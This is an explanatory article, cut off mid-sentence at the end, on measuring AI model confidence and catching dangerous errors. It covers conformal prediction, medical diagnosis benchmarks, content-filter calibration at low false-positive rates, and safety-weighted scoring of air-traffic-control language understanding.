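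The drawback is the number of cases people have to handle, which depends on discrimination. The base-rate classifier, which gives every call a 20% chance of being an emergency, has only 80% confidence in its labels, so a rule requiring 95% confidence would send every call to a person.

A low error rate among the accepted answers can also hide dangerous mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calls are emergencies, and the model's target is an error rate of at most 5% on the calls it decides. It decides 800 calls and gets 32 wrong, an error rate of 4%. If all 32 mistakes are emergencies labelled harmless, the model has met its target but missed almost a third of the emergencies.

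Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single one. The set should contain the right label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, and this guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

1. Collect *n* labelled cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its true label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted failure rate *α*, take the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the cutoff.
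4. For each new case, include every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 past calls and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A call with probabilities of 55% for "routine" and 45% for "urgent" gets both labels, so a nurse should decide. A call with probabilities of 95% and 5% gets only "routine".

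The guarantee holds if the old and new cases come from the same source in no meaningful order. A poor model can also meet it, but many of its sets will contain both labels, leaving most of the work to the nurse.

Like the abstention rule, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 10% of calls are urgent, a 90% guarantee allows the model to miss every one of them. An emergency service can avoid this by computing a separate cutoff for "urgent" from past urgent calls alone. If the service permits a 5% failure rate, then on average at least 95% of new urgent calls will have "urgent" in their set. This requires at least 19 past urgent calls, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and the service has to include "urgent" in every set.

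An abstention threshold depends on the model's confidence staying calibrated when the cases change. If answers with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time on new cases, the model will keep many answers that it should have passed to a person. A separate conformal cutoff for urgent calls still works if such calls become rarer or more common, as long as they still look the same. It can fail if patients start arriving with an unfamiliar illness that the model scores as routine.

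An update to the model can cause the same problem even if the cases don't change, because the new version may assign them different probabilities. The service then has to run the new version on its labelled cases and choose its thresholds again.

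## Medical tests: accuracy, confidence and dangerous errors

Medical exams and published case reports contain thousands of cases with known answers, so researchers can use them to check both a model's labels and its confidence. The best systems are now very accurate on such cases. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*. In this diagnostic system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses.

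*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, says that Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally send the hardest cases to specialists. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, attributes much of the system's ability to the underlying models. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, performed best.

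Both news reports give figures for accuracy and cost but none for confidence, so they do not show whether a doctor could have used the system's confidence to identify the 17% of hard cases it got wrong.

### Dangerous errors in radiology questions

Overall accuracy also counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two, using 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions with 865 answer options in total. Before any model answered, a radiologist labelled 289 options "high-risk" because acting on them could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A stricter label, "unsafe", was given to the 85 options that directly supported an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation.

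The researchers tested 34 models that anyone can download and run. They included Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and Gemma 4, from 2026. Each model had to reply with only the letter of an option, under six conditions:

- **Closed book:** the model saw only the question and the options.
- **Clean evidence:** it also saw a short explanation, written by a clinician, that supported the right answer.
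- **Conflict evidence:** the explanation contained one additional, distracting sentence.
- **Standard retrieval:** the model saw passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.
- **Agentic retrieval:** a separate AI pipeline searched Radiopaedia for evidence on each option and wrote a report for the model.
- **Maximum context:** retrieved passages filled nearly all the space the model had for reading.

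Confidence in this study means agreement. Most models answered each question 20 times. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of replies that chose option *i* and *k* is the number of options, the score is

$$\text{confidence}=1-\frac{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}{\ln(k+1)}$$

The extra 1 allows for invalid replies. Wind and colleagues called an answer dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, the chosen option was high-risk or unsafe, and the confidence score was at least 0.80. That minimum score is demanding. On a four-option question, 19 matching replies out of 20 score 0.88, but an 18-to-2 split scores 0.798 and just misses it.

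The table shows averages over the 34 models. The last column divides the high-risk error rate by the total error rate.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
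| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

Clean evidence, written by a radiologist who knew the right answers, raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and cut dangerous overconfidence by four fifths. This shows that models can use a correct explanation when they have one, but a hospital that already had one for each patient would have little need for the model. Wind and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit.

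One distracting sentence reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points, but high-risk errors rose by about a third and dangerous overconfidence by almost half. Both rose from a low base, and the increase in high-risk errors amounts to about two more per model over the 200 questions.

### Do safety and accuracy diverge?

The table supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. Across the six conditions, the correlation between accuracy and the high-risk error rate is −0.99, so conditions with higher accuracy nearly always had fewer dangerous errors. The two conditions with clinician-written evidence largely account for this figure, and the correlation among the other four is −0.64.

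The proportion of errors that were high-risk did not improve, staying between 40% and 47% in every condition. A model that chose randomly among the wrong options would do about the same, since the questions have 665 wrong options and 289 high-risk labels (43% as many), nearly all of which belong to wrong options. More accurate systems made fewer dangerous errors, but there is no evidence that they were better at avoiding the dangerous options when they erred.

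Accuracy and safety diverged most clearly with agentic retrieval, which was more accurate than standard retrieval but produced more high-risk errors and more dangerous overconfidence. Compared with the closed-book condition, agentic retrieval reduced dangerous overconfidence in 14 models and increased it in 18.

The evidence that agentic retrieval itself causes this is limited. The differences in accuracy and dangerous overconfidence between the two retrieval methods amount to four or five questions per model, and Wind and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance. All 34 models were also given the same report on each question, so one misleading report could lead many of them to the same wrong answer.

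The results are more worrying for anyone who plans to use agreement as a filter. In the closed-book condition, the model made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions. On 8.0% of questions it showed dangerous overconfidence, meaning that it made a high-risk error and gave almost the same answer every time. These cases made up about two thirds of the high-risk errors, and over three quarters with agentic retrieval. A rule that sent only inconsistent answers to a radiologist would have missed most of the high-risk errors.

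Asking several models is not a reliable safeguard either. Wind and colleagues took majority votes in four groups of three models. In the closed-book condition, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. Dangerous errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On the worst one, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option.

The absolute rates depend heavily on who labelled the options. A second, less experienced radiologist confirmed 269 of the first radiologist's 289 high-risk labels but also marked roughly 330 other options as high-risk, so agreement on the high-risk labels was only 59.8%. Under the second radiologist's labels, a much larger share of the models' errors would count as dangerous. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves because the same labels apply throughout.

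### Stated confidence on examination questions

Stated confidence is the easiest signal for a doctor or patient to obtain, since they only have to ask the model. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The study used 655 questions from 2023 licensing examinations in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. Twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier, stated their confidence by dividing 100 percentage points among each question's four options.

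On average, the models stated 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The paper reports GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 points as the largest, although its table gives Llama 3 70B a gap of 5.9. The overlap in confidence between right and wrong answers matters more than the size of the gap. GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of about 15 points for both. If the scores followed normal distributions, using them to separate its right answers from its wrong ones would give an AUROC of about 0.60, only a little better than guessing.

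Weaker models tended to state higher confidence. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 75.5%, whereas GPT-4o was right 73.8% of the time with an average confidence of 63%. GPT-4o was overconfident in other medical studies but underconfident on this test, possibly because it had to divide 100 points among all the options, which may have prompted it to consider the alternatives.

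Newer models were better calibrated. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models at Charité, Berlin's university hospital. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset. After a model answered a question, they showed it the question and its answer in a second prompt and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

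| Model | Released | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but the second-worst calibration. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 1.5 times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An organisation that chose among these models by accuracy alone could easily pick one with less reliable confidence.

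Calibration also varied by specialty, from an average error of 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Chance accounts for part of these errors, but too little to explain the difference between the best and worst specialties. With 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 90% confidence would typically show an error of about 0.02. Boie and colleagues did not control for question difficulty or style, so the difference could come from the questions rather than the specialty.

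The study did not report discrimination, so it does not show whether the models' confidence could have helped anyone find the errors.

### Token probability compared with stated confidence

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) measured discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Nine models answered questions from the US medical licensing examination and stated their confidence in the same reply. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. They ran the tests in May, June and December 2024. The main analysis covers 2,487 questions, although parts of the paper give the number as 2,522.

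The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones in six of the models.

| Model | Released | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3 Mini | April 2024 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

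In all nine models, token probability was a better guide than stated confidence to whether an answer was right. Stated confidence was nearly always above 80% and usually a multiple of five, so many right and wrong answers had the same score.

Using token probability to choose which of GPT-4o's answers to check would catch more errors, with less work, than using stated confidence. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so 1,000 answers would include 110 errors. At the best threshold for token probability, a person would review 283 answers and find 96 of the errors. At the best threshold for stated confidence, they would review 384 answers and find 81.

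Those numbers are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the same questions they used to evaluate it. The threshold for GPT-4o's token probability rounds to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 99% could still need checking. Few users would guess this without labelled cases. Token probability ranked the answers well, but the models were generally overconfident.

The study also tested perplexity, the statistical measure of fluency. Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity on its own replies had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the probability of the letter alone. The replies followed a fixed template, "The correct answer is: [letter]. My confidence level is: [number]." Most of those words are equally easy to predict whether the letter is right or wrong, so including them makes the measure less informative. Perplexity still did better than stated confidence, which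 had an AUROC of 0.58. But because the calculation included the letter's own probability and the wording barely varied, this does not mean that smoother writing indicated a correct answer.

Token probability worked less well in some other settings. For example, Phi-3 Mini's AUROC fell to 0.56 on questions from mainland China. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their developers did not give users access to token probabilities at the time. None of the nine models was a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to models that reason in writing before they answer.

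### Agreement and stated confidence on ultrasound cases

Agreement is an obvious alternative for reasoning models. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with stated confidence on 94 teaching cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case included images and five possible diagnoses. The society's members, mainly radiologists and trainees, had a median success rate of 59%.

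Four models each answered every case 20 times. The researchers also gave each option a combined score by multiplying the share of replies that chose it by the average confidence stated in those replies. For example, if 12 of 20 replies chose the same diagnosis with an average confidence of 80%, its combined score was 48%.

| Model version | Accuracy, first answer | AUROC: stated / agreement / combined | Calibration error: stated / agreement / combined |
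|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 74% | 0.53 / 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.21 / 0.17 / 0.12 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 67% | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.18 / 0.21 / 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 49% | 0.71 / 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.30 / 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 44% | 0.60 / 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.41 / 0.36 |

The stated confidence figures come from each model's first reply. Agreement was much better than stated confidence for Gemini 3 Pro, but the two were similar for the other three models. With only 94 cases, small differences mean little. For instance, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's agreement score runs from 0.63 to 0.85.

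The combined score had the lowest calibration error for all four models in this comparison. Some of this improvement is arithmetic, because multiplying a share by a confidence below 100% always gives a smaller number, which helps any overconfident model. The researchers also devised the score after seeing these data, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

Repeated sampling also takes time. GPT-5 needed an average of 71 seconds to answer a case once and over 29 minutes to answer it 20 times in succession. Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable results, but these took GPT-5 nearly 16 minutes, so the signal would arrive too late to be useful on an emergency line. A developer can shorten the wait by running the samples in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

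Neither study compared all three signals on the same questions. GPT-4o, however, appears in all four studies of examination and teaching questions.

| Study | Task | Accuracy | Confidence results for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Licensing questions in five specialties | 74% | Stated: 64% when right, 59% when wrong |
| Boie and colleagues | Examination questions in 20 specialties | 86% | Stated: calibration error 0.13 |
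| Bentegeac and colleagues | US licensing questions | 89% | AUROC: stated 0.70, token probability 0.87 |
| Han and colleagues | Ultrasound cases with images | 44% | AUROC: stated 0.60, agreement 0.58 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.13 on written examination questions and 0.47 on ultrasound cases. The studies used different instructions and may have used different versions of the model, but most of the increase is probably due to the fall in accuracy from 86% to 44%. The model's stated confidence did not drop enough to match the greater difficulty of the ultrasound cases. A hospital that had checked calibration only on examination questions would not have detected this problem.

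Token probability has the strongest support as a confidence measure for models that output a letter without reasoning first. Agreement can help with reasoning models, but how much varies by model. Stated confidence is the least dependable of the three across these studies, although it did as well as agreement in some of the newer models.

### When calibration measures favour different models

Even a test that includes confidence can lead people to choose the wrong model if it relies on a single measure. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro between February and June 2026 on records of 200 real patients, each with one of four autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Biopsies and immunological tests had confirmed each diagnosis. The models received a photograph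 and clinical details but not the results of those tests.

Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Claude also had the lower Brier score, 0.047 against 0.056, although this difference was not statistically significant. But Gemini was clearly better on expected calibration error, at 0.08 against Claude's 0.25.

The models also placed each answer in one of three confidence levels. The published percentages give the following counts.

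| Confidence | Claude: answers | Claude: errors | Gemini: answers | Gemini: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–49%) | 18 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate (50–79%) | 94 | 2 | 72 | 20 |
| High (80–100%) | 88 | 0 | 128 | 8 |

Claude's calibration error seems to come mainly from underconfidence. Its moderate-confidence answers were right 98% of the time, far more often than their label implied. Its confidence ratings were still excellent for finding errors. A specialist who reviewed only the 18 low-confidence answers would have found 14 of the 16 errors. With Gemini, the specialist would have had to review 72 answers to find 20 of the 28 errors, and the other eight had high confidence.

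Claude was therefore much more useful for deciding which cases to pass to a person, despite its worse calibration error. A developer with enough labelled cases could also correct Claude's underconfidence, but correcting Gemini's confidence could not identify which eight of its 128 high-confidence answers are wrong.

The two models also made many of the same mistakes. In 12 cases, both confused linear IgA disease with mucous membrane pemphigoid, two diseases that can look alike without laboratory tests. Comparing the models' answers would not have exposed those errors, just as majority voting failed on some radiology questions.

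### Confident errors in answers for patients

A model that explains a result to a patient has to write prose, so a gap between fluency and accuracy can be easier to see than in a multiple-choice test. For *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports. GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Grok 4 (July 2025) answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

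Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded all 12,000 answers. Radiologists checked 1,200 of them, and Gemini's grades matched the radiologists' final consensus 90.5% of the time. The answers were accurate and complete for 98.1% of questions about the meaning of terms, but for only 82.3% of questions about how certain a diagnosis was.

The graders found 146 clinically significant errors in the models' answers, and the models had rated their confidence at 8 or more for 129 of them (88%). That share has to be compared with how often the models gave such high ratings across all their answers, which the last column estimates from the study's published error rates.

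| Model | Clinically significant errors | Of these, confidence 8 or more | All answers with confidence 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 113 | 106 (94%) | about 99% |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 7 (100%) | about 99% or more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 16 (62%) | about 97% |

GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 reported high confidence in almost every answer, so their ratings were little or no help. Claude's ratings were more useful. It rated its confidence below 8 for only about 3% of its answers, but these included 10 of its 26 worst errors. The sample is small, and the other 16 errors would still have reached the patient with high confidence.

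Shin and colleagues describe a "fluency-reasoning gap", in which a professional tone hides factual mistakes. In one example, a model was told that a patient was 87 and had fallen, and it reported a rib fracture that the radiology report did not confirm. The researchers also suggest that polished writing misled some of the radiologists, who initially overlooked errors. The study supports the first point better than the second. It found serious errors in well-written answers, but it did not vary their style or measure their fluency, so it cannot show that the style caused anyone to miss a mistake.

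### What examination questions cannot show about patients

An examination question gives the relevant facts and usually has one right answer among the options. When Wind and colleagues wrote new questions, they excluded cases that were too obscure or that a reader could not solve from text alone. Patients may leave out an important symptom, describe it vaguely or have a condition that no one has considered. People who consult a chatbot also choose what to tell it.

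The mix of cases is artificial too. Abou-Bakr and colleagues used 50 patients with each disease, although linear IgA disease is much rarer than some of the others. When they recalculated the results with linear IgA disease as 5% of cases, Claude's accuracy rose from 92% to 96.8% and Gemini's from 86% to 94%, because the disease on which the models were least accurate counted for less.

Models may also have seen published questions during training. Han and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy on cases from before and after February 2025 and found no significant difference. But the newer group contained only 22 cases, so its measured accuracy could easily be off by 20 percentage points, and the comparison rules out only a very large effect.

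MAI-DxO's test was closer to clinical practice because the system had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. It was still a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test did not establish how using the system would affect patients. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a clinical study of the system with patients, including some in the emergency department.

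## Content-filter and air-traffic tests: errors that averages hide

Companies that run chatbots often use a second model as a filter. It labels each message safe or unsafe before the chatbot answers, or checks the answer before the user sees it. Most messages are harmless, so even a modest false positive rate blocks many of them. If a service receives a million harmless messages a day, a rate of 15% blocks 150,000 and a rate of 1% blocks 10,000. A company may therefore refuse to go above 1%. It then needs to know how much dangerous content the filter catches at that rate, and average accuracy can be a poor guide to that.

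### Filters that reason before they answer

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) used two tasks to measure how written reasoning affects filters at low false positive rates. In safety classification, a model labelled a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. In hallucination detection, it received a question, a reference text and an answer, and decided whether the text supported the answer.

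The researchers tested five standard models from the Llama and Qwen families and three reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They also tested models fine-tuned for each task, including a version of Llama 3 8B that they trained as a safety filter.

The researchers tested every model with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, they added the opening of a fixed answer format to the end of the prompt, so that the next token had to be the label. They read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" and rescaled them to sum to 100%. With reasoning, the model wrote its reasoning first, and the researchers added the same opening after it.

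Reasoning raised the fine-tuned safety filter's accuracy from about 77% to 81%. At the usual threshold of 50%, the reasoning filter caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the threshold was raised so that the filter flagged only 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones. The same filter answering directly, without reasoning, caught 40.0% at that false positive rate.

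The loss was much smaller in some other models. The table shows average results on safety classification for the five standard models, which had no extra training as filters. The combined method averages the probabilities from the two modes.

| Model | Accuracy: reasoning / direct / combined | Recall at 1% false positives: reasoning / direct / combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 65.8% / 54.5% / 67.2% | 3.5% / 21.7% / 20.0% |
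| Llama 3 8B | 77.7% / 80.0% / 79.0% | 29.5% / 31.8% / 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% / 78.6% / 79.2% | 21.7% / 33.5% / 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9% / 79.4% / 81.8% | 30.4% / 32.6% / 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8% / 80.5% / 82.2% | 24.1% / 36.1% / 33.0% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's recall was only 2.3 points lower with reasoning than without it. Fine-tuning lowered its recall with reasoning by 15.7 points, to 13.8%, and raised its recall without reasoning by 8.2 points, to 40.0%, so most of the final gap appeared during fine-tuning.

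The loss in recall also depends on the 1% limit on false positives. At a false positive rate of 15%, reasoning lowered recall by less than 1.5 points for four of the five standard models, and only Llama 3 1B still had a large drop. An emergency line that accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a patient might therefore lose little recall by letting a model reason.

### How a false alarm becomes certain

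Chegini and colleagues tested how reasoning affected confidence by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the label probabilities at that point. In one example, the standard Llama 3 8B initially gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being "unsafe", but this rose to 99% by the end of its reasoning. A threshold of 50% would have let the message through at the start, but only a threshold above 99% would have done so by the end.

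The researchers found the same rise when they averaged over all the false alarms. Part of the rise comes from how they chose the cases, because a text counts as a false alarm only if its probability ends above 50%. Without reasoning, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and added 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. But in the false alarms that remained, the model ended up nearly certain that the text was unsafe.

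Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on how the filter ranks the texts, so extreme probabilities do not in themselves reduce it. Recall falls because the filter ranks its false alarms as high as the dangerous texts.

A rough calculation shows how poorly the fine-tuned filter ranks the texts it flags. Out of 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe texts, it flags about 153 safe and 769 unsafe ones at the usual threshold. To meet the 1% limit, it can keep only 10 of the 153 false alarms, or about one in 15. If its probabilities were useless for ranking the flagged texts, it would also keep about one in 15 of the unsafe ones, for a recall of 5%. Its actual recall of 13.8% is not much better. When the filter answered directly, more of its errors had moderate probabilities, so a higher threshold could remove them while still flagging many unsafe texts.

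### Stated confidence and two partial remedies

The researchers also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the model's average recall on safety classification at a 1% false positive rate.

| | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Token probability had a large advantage over stated confidence for direct answers. After reasoning, the advantage was small, and stated confidence did better on three of the nine test sets. On several others, stated confidence had zero recall, which can happen because models state so few different values. If 2% of safe texts and half of the unsafe ones all receive "unsafe, 100", even the strictest threshold flags too many safe texts to meet the 1% limit, so the only option is to flag nothing.

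Combining the modes recovered most of what the standard models had lost through reasoning. On one set of hallucination tests, about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B had a recall of 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the combined method. However, the combined method requires running the model twice for every text, and Qwen2.5 32B still had higher recall on safety classification with the direct answer alone.

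An easier remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. With reasoning on, this instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot messages, from 21.5% to 40.1%, but answering directly without reasoning still did better overall.

### Calibration in content filters

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trace filters' overconfidence to how they are trained. A conventional filter learns to predict a single token, the label, so it can rely on a few suspicious phrases and neglect the rest of the text. They trained an alternative, LLaDA-Guard, from a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one.

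LLaDA-Guard hides some words in a message and estimates how well it can restore them under each of two assumptions, that the message is safe and that it is unsafe. The difference gives a score *s*, which it converts into a probability:

$$s=\ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe})-\ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{safe}),\qquad P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{text})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The score uses predictability, which perplexity also measures. Comparing how predictable a message is under each label can reveal whether it is dangerous, which its predictability alone does not. A score of 2 gives an 88% probability of "unsafe" if safe and unsafe messages are equally common. If only 2% of a service's messages are unsafe, the same score gives a probability of about 13%.

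Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other filters. The table includes F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are truly unsafe):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. The last column shows accuracy on harmless messages with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

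| Filter | Ranking score | F1 at a 50% threshold | Accuracy on alarming but harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 80.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 | 77.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 84.9 | 87.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 78.1 | 94.8% |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average calibration error, 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but made more errors with over 90% confidence. The researchers fed messages to the filters a tenth at a time. The conventional filters' probabilities often jumped to near certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's changed more gradually.

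The filters differ in their training data as well as their method, so the method may not explain the whole difference in calibration. Lek and colleagues cite an earlier study, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2025), as evidence that filters are overconfident on jailbreaks, messages written to get around a model's safety rules. A company that measured calibration only on ordinary messages could miss this overconfidence.

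### Fluent controllers with the wrong instructions

Air traffic controllers speak in short standard phrases, which makes their style easy to imitate. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller for a real flight over San Francisco Bay, replying in turn to each of the pilot's recorded transmissions. The models reliably reproduced the form of controllers' speech but not its operational content. One model answered "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and handed the pilot over to Hayward. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's words, the model named the right facility and frequency.

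This was a writing task based on one flight, but it shows why a similarity test can mislead. An instruction with the wrong frequency may share nearly all its words with the correct one. Researchers who study how instructions are understood have therefore begun to weight errors by their consequences.

### One wrong runway and one wrong greeting

In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 transcribed radio messages from Singapore Changi Airport. Each model had to identify the type of action, such as "taxi" or "hold", and extract details such as the aircraft's callsign and the runway. Five tower controllers from Beijing rated how much missing or misinterpreting each kind of detail would affect safety. Their average ratings became weights between 0 and 1.

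In an invented example, the instruction is "Good morning, Singapore 12, taxi via Alpha to runway 02 left." One model outputs "02 right" instead of "02 left", and another outputs "good evening" instead of "good morning".

| Detail | Weight | Wrong runway | Wrong greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting: good morning | 0.05 | right | wrong |
| Callsign: Singapore 12 | 1.00 | right | right |
| Taxiway: Alpha | 0.90 | right | right |
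| Runway: 02 left | 0.95 | wrong | right |
| **F1** | | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Weighted score** | | **67%** | **98%** |

Both models extract four details and get three right, so their precision, recall and F1 are all 75%. The weighted score is the weight of the correct details divided by the total weight of 2.90. It is 1.95/2.90 (67%) for the model that gets the runway wrong and 2.85/2.90 (98%) for the model that gets the greeting wrong.

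The researchers also calculated an action score, which counts only the details that are critical to the action. A model that misidentifies the action scores zero if the action is high-risk, such as taxiing. Its score is multiplied by 0.4 if the risk is medium and by 0.8 if the risk is low. The last column of the next table shows the share of messages for which a model got the action and every critical detail right.

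| Model | F1 for details | Weighted score for details | Action score | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 26% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 18% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 42% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 16% |
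| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 9% |

DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5.1 look equally good by F1, but GPT-5.1 understood more than four times as many messages completely.

But weighting the details made almost no difference. Runways were only 68 of the 4,779 details in the test. A model that missed every runway would get about 1.4% of the details wrong, or about 1.8% by weight, so either average could still look excellent. Some models came close, with runway accuracy below 20%. Weights can account for how serious a mistake is in one message, but a rare kind of mistake can still have little effect on an average over many messages. An airport would need to see the results for runways separately.

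### When correct details should not compensate

Even the weighted score gives 67% to an instruction that sends an aircraft to the wrong runway. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, a later study with some of the same researchers, proposed a score in which correct details cannot make up for a critical mistake. It uses a weighted geometric mean:

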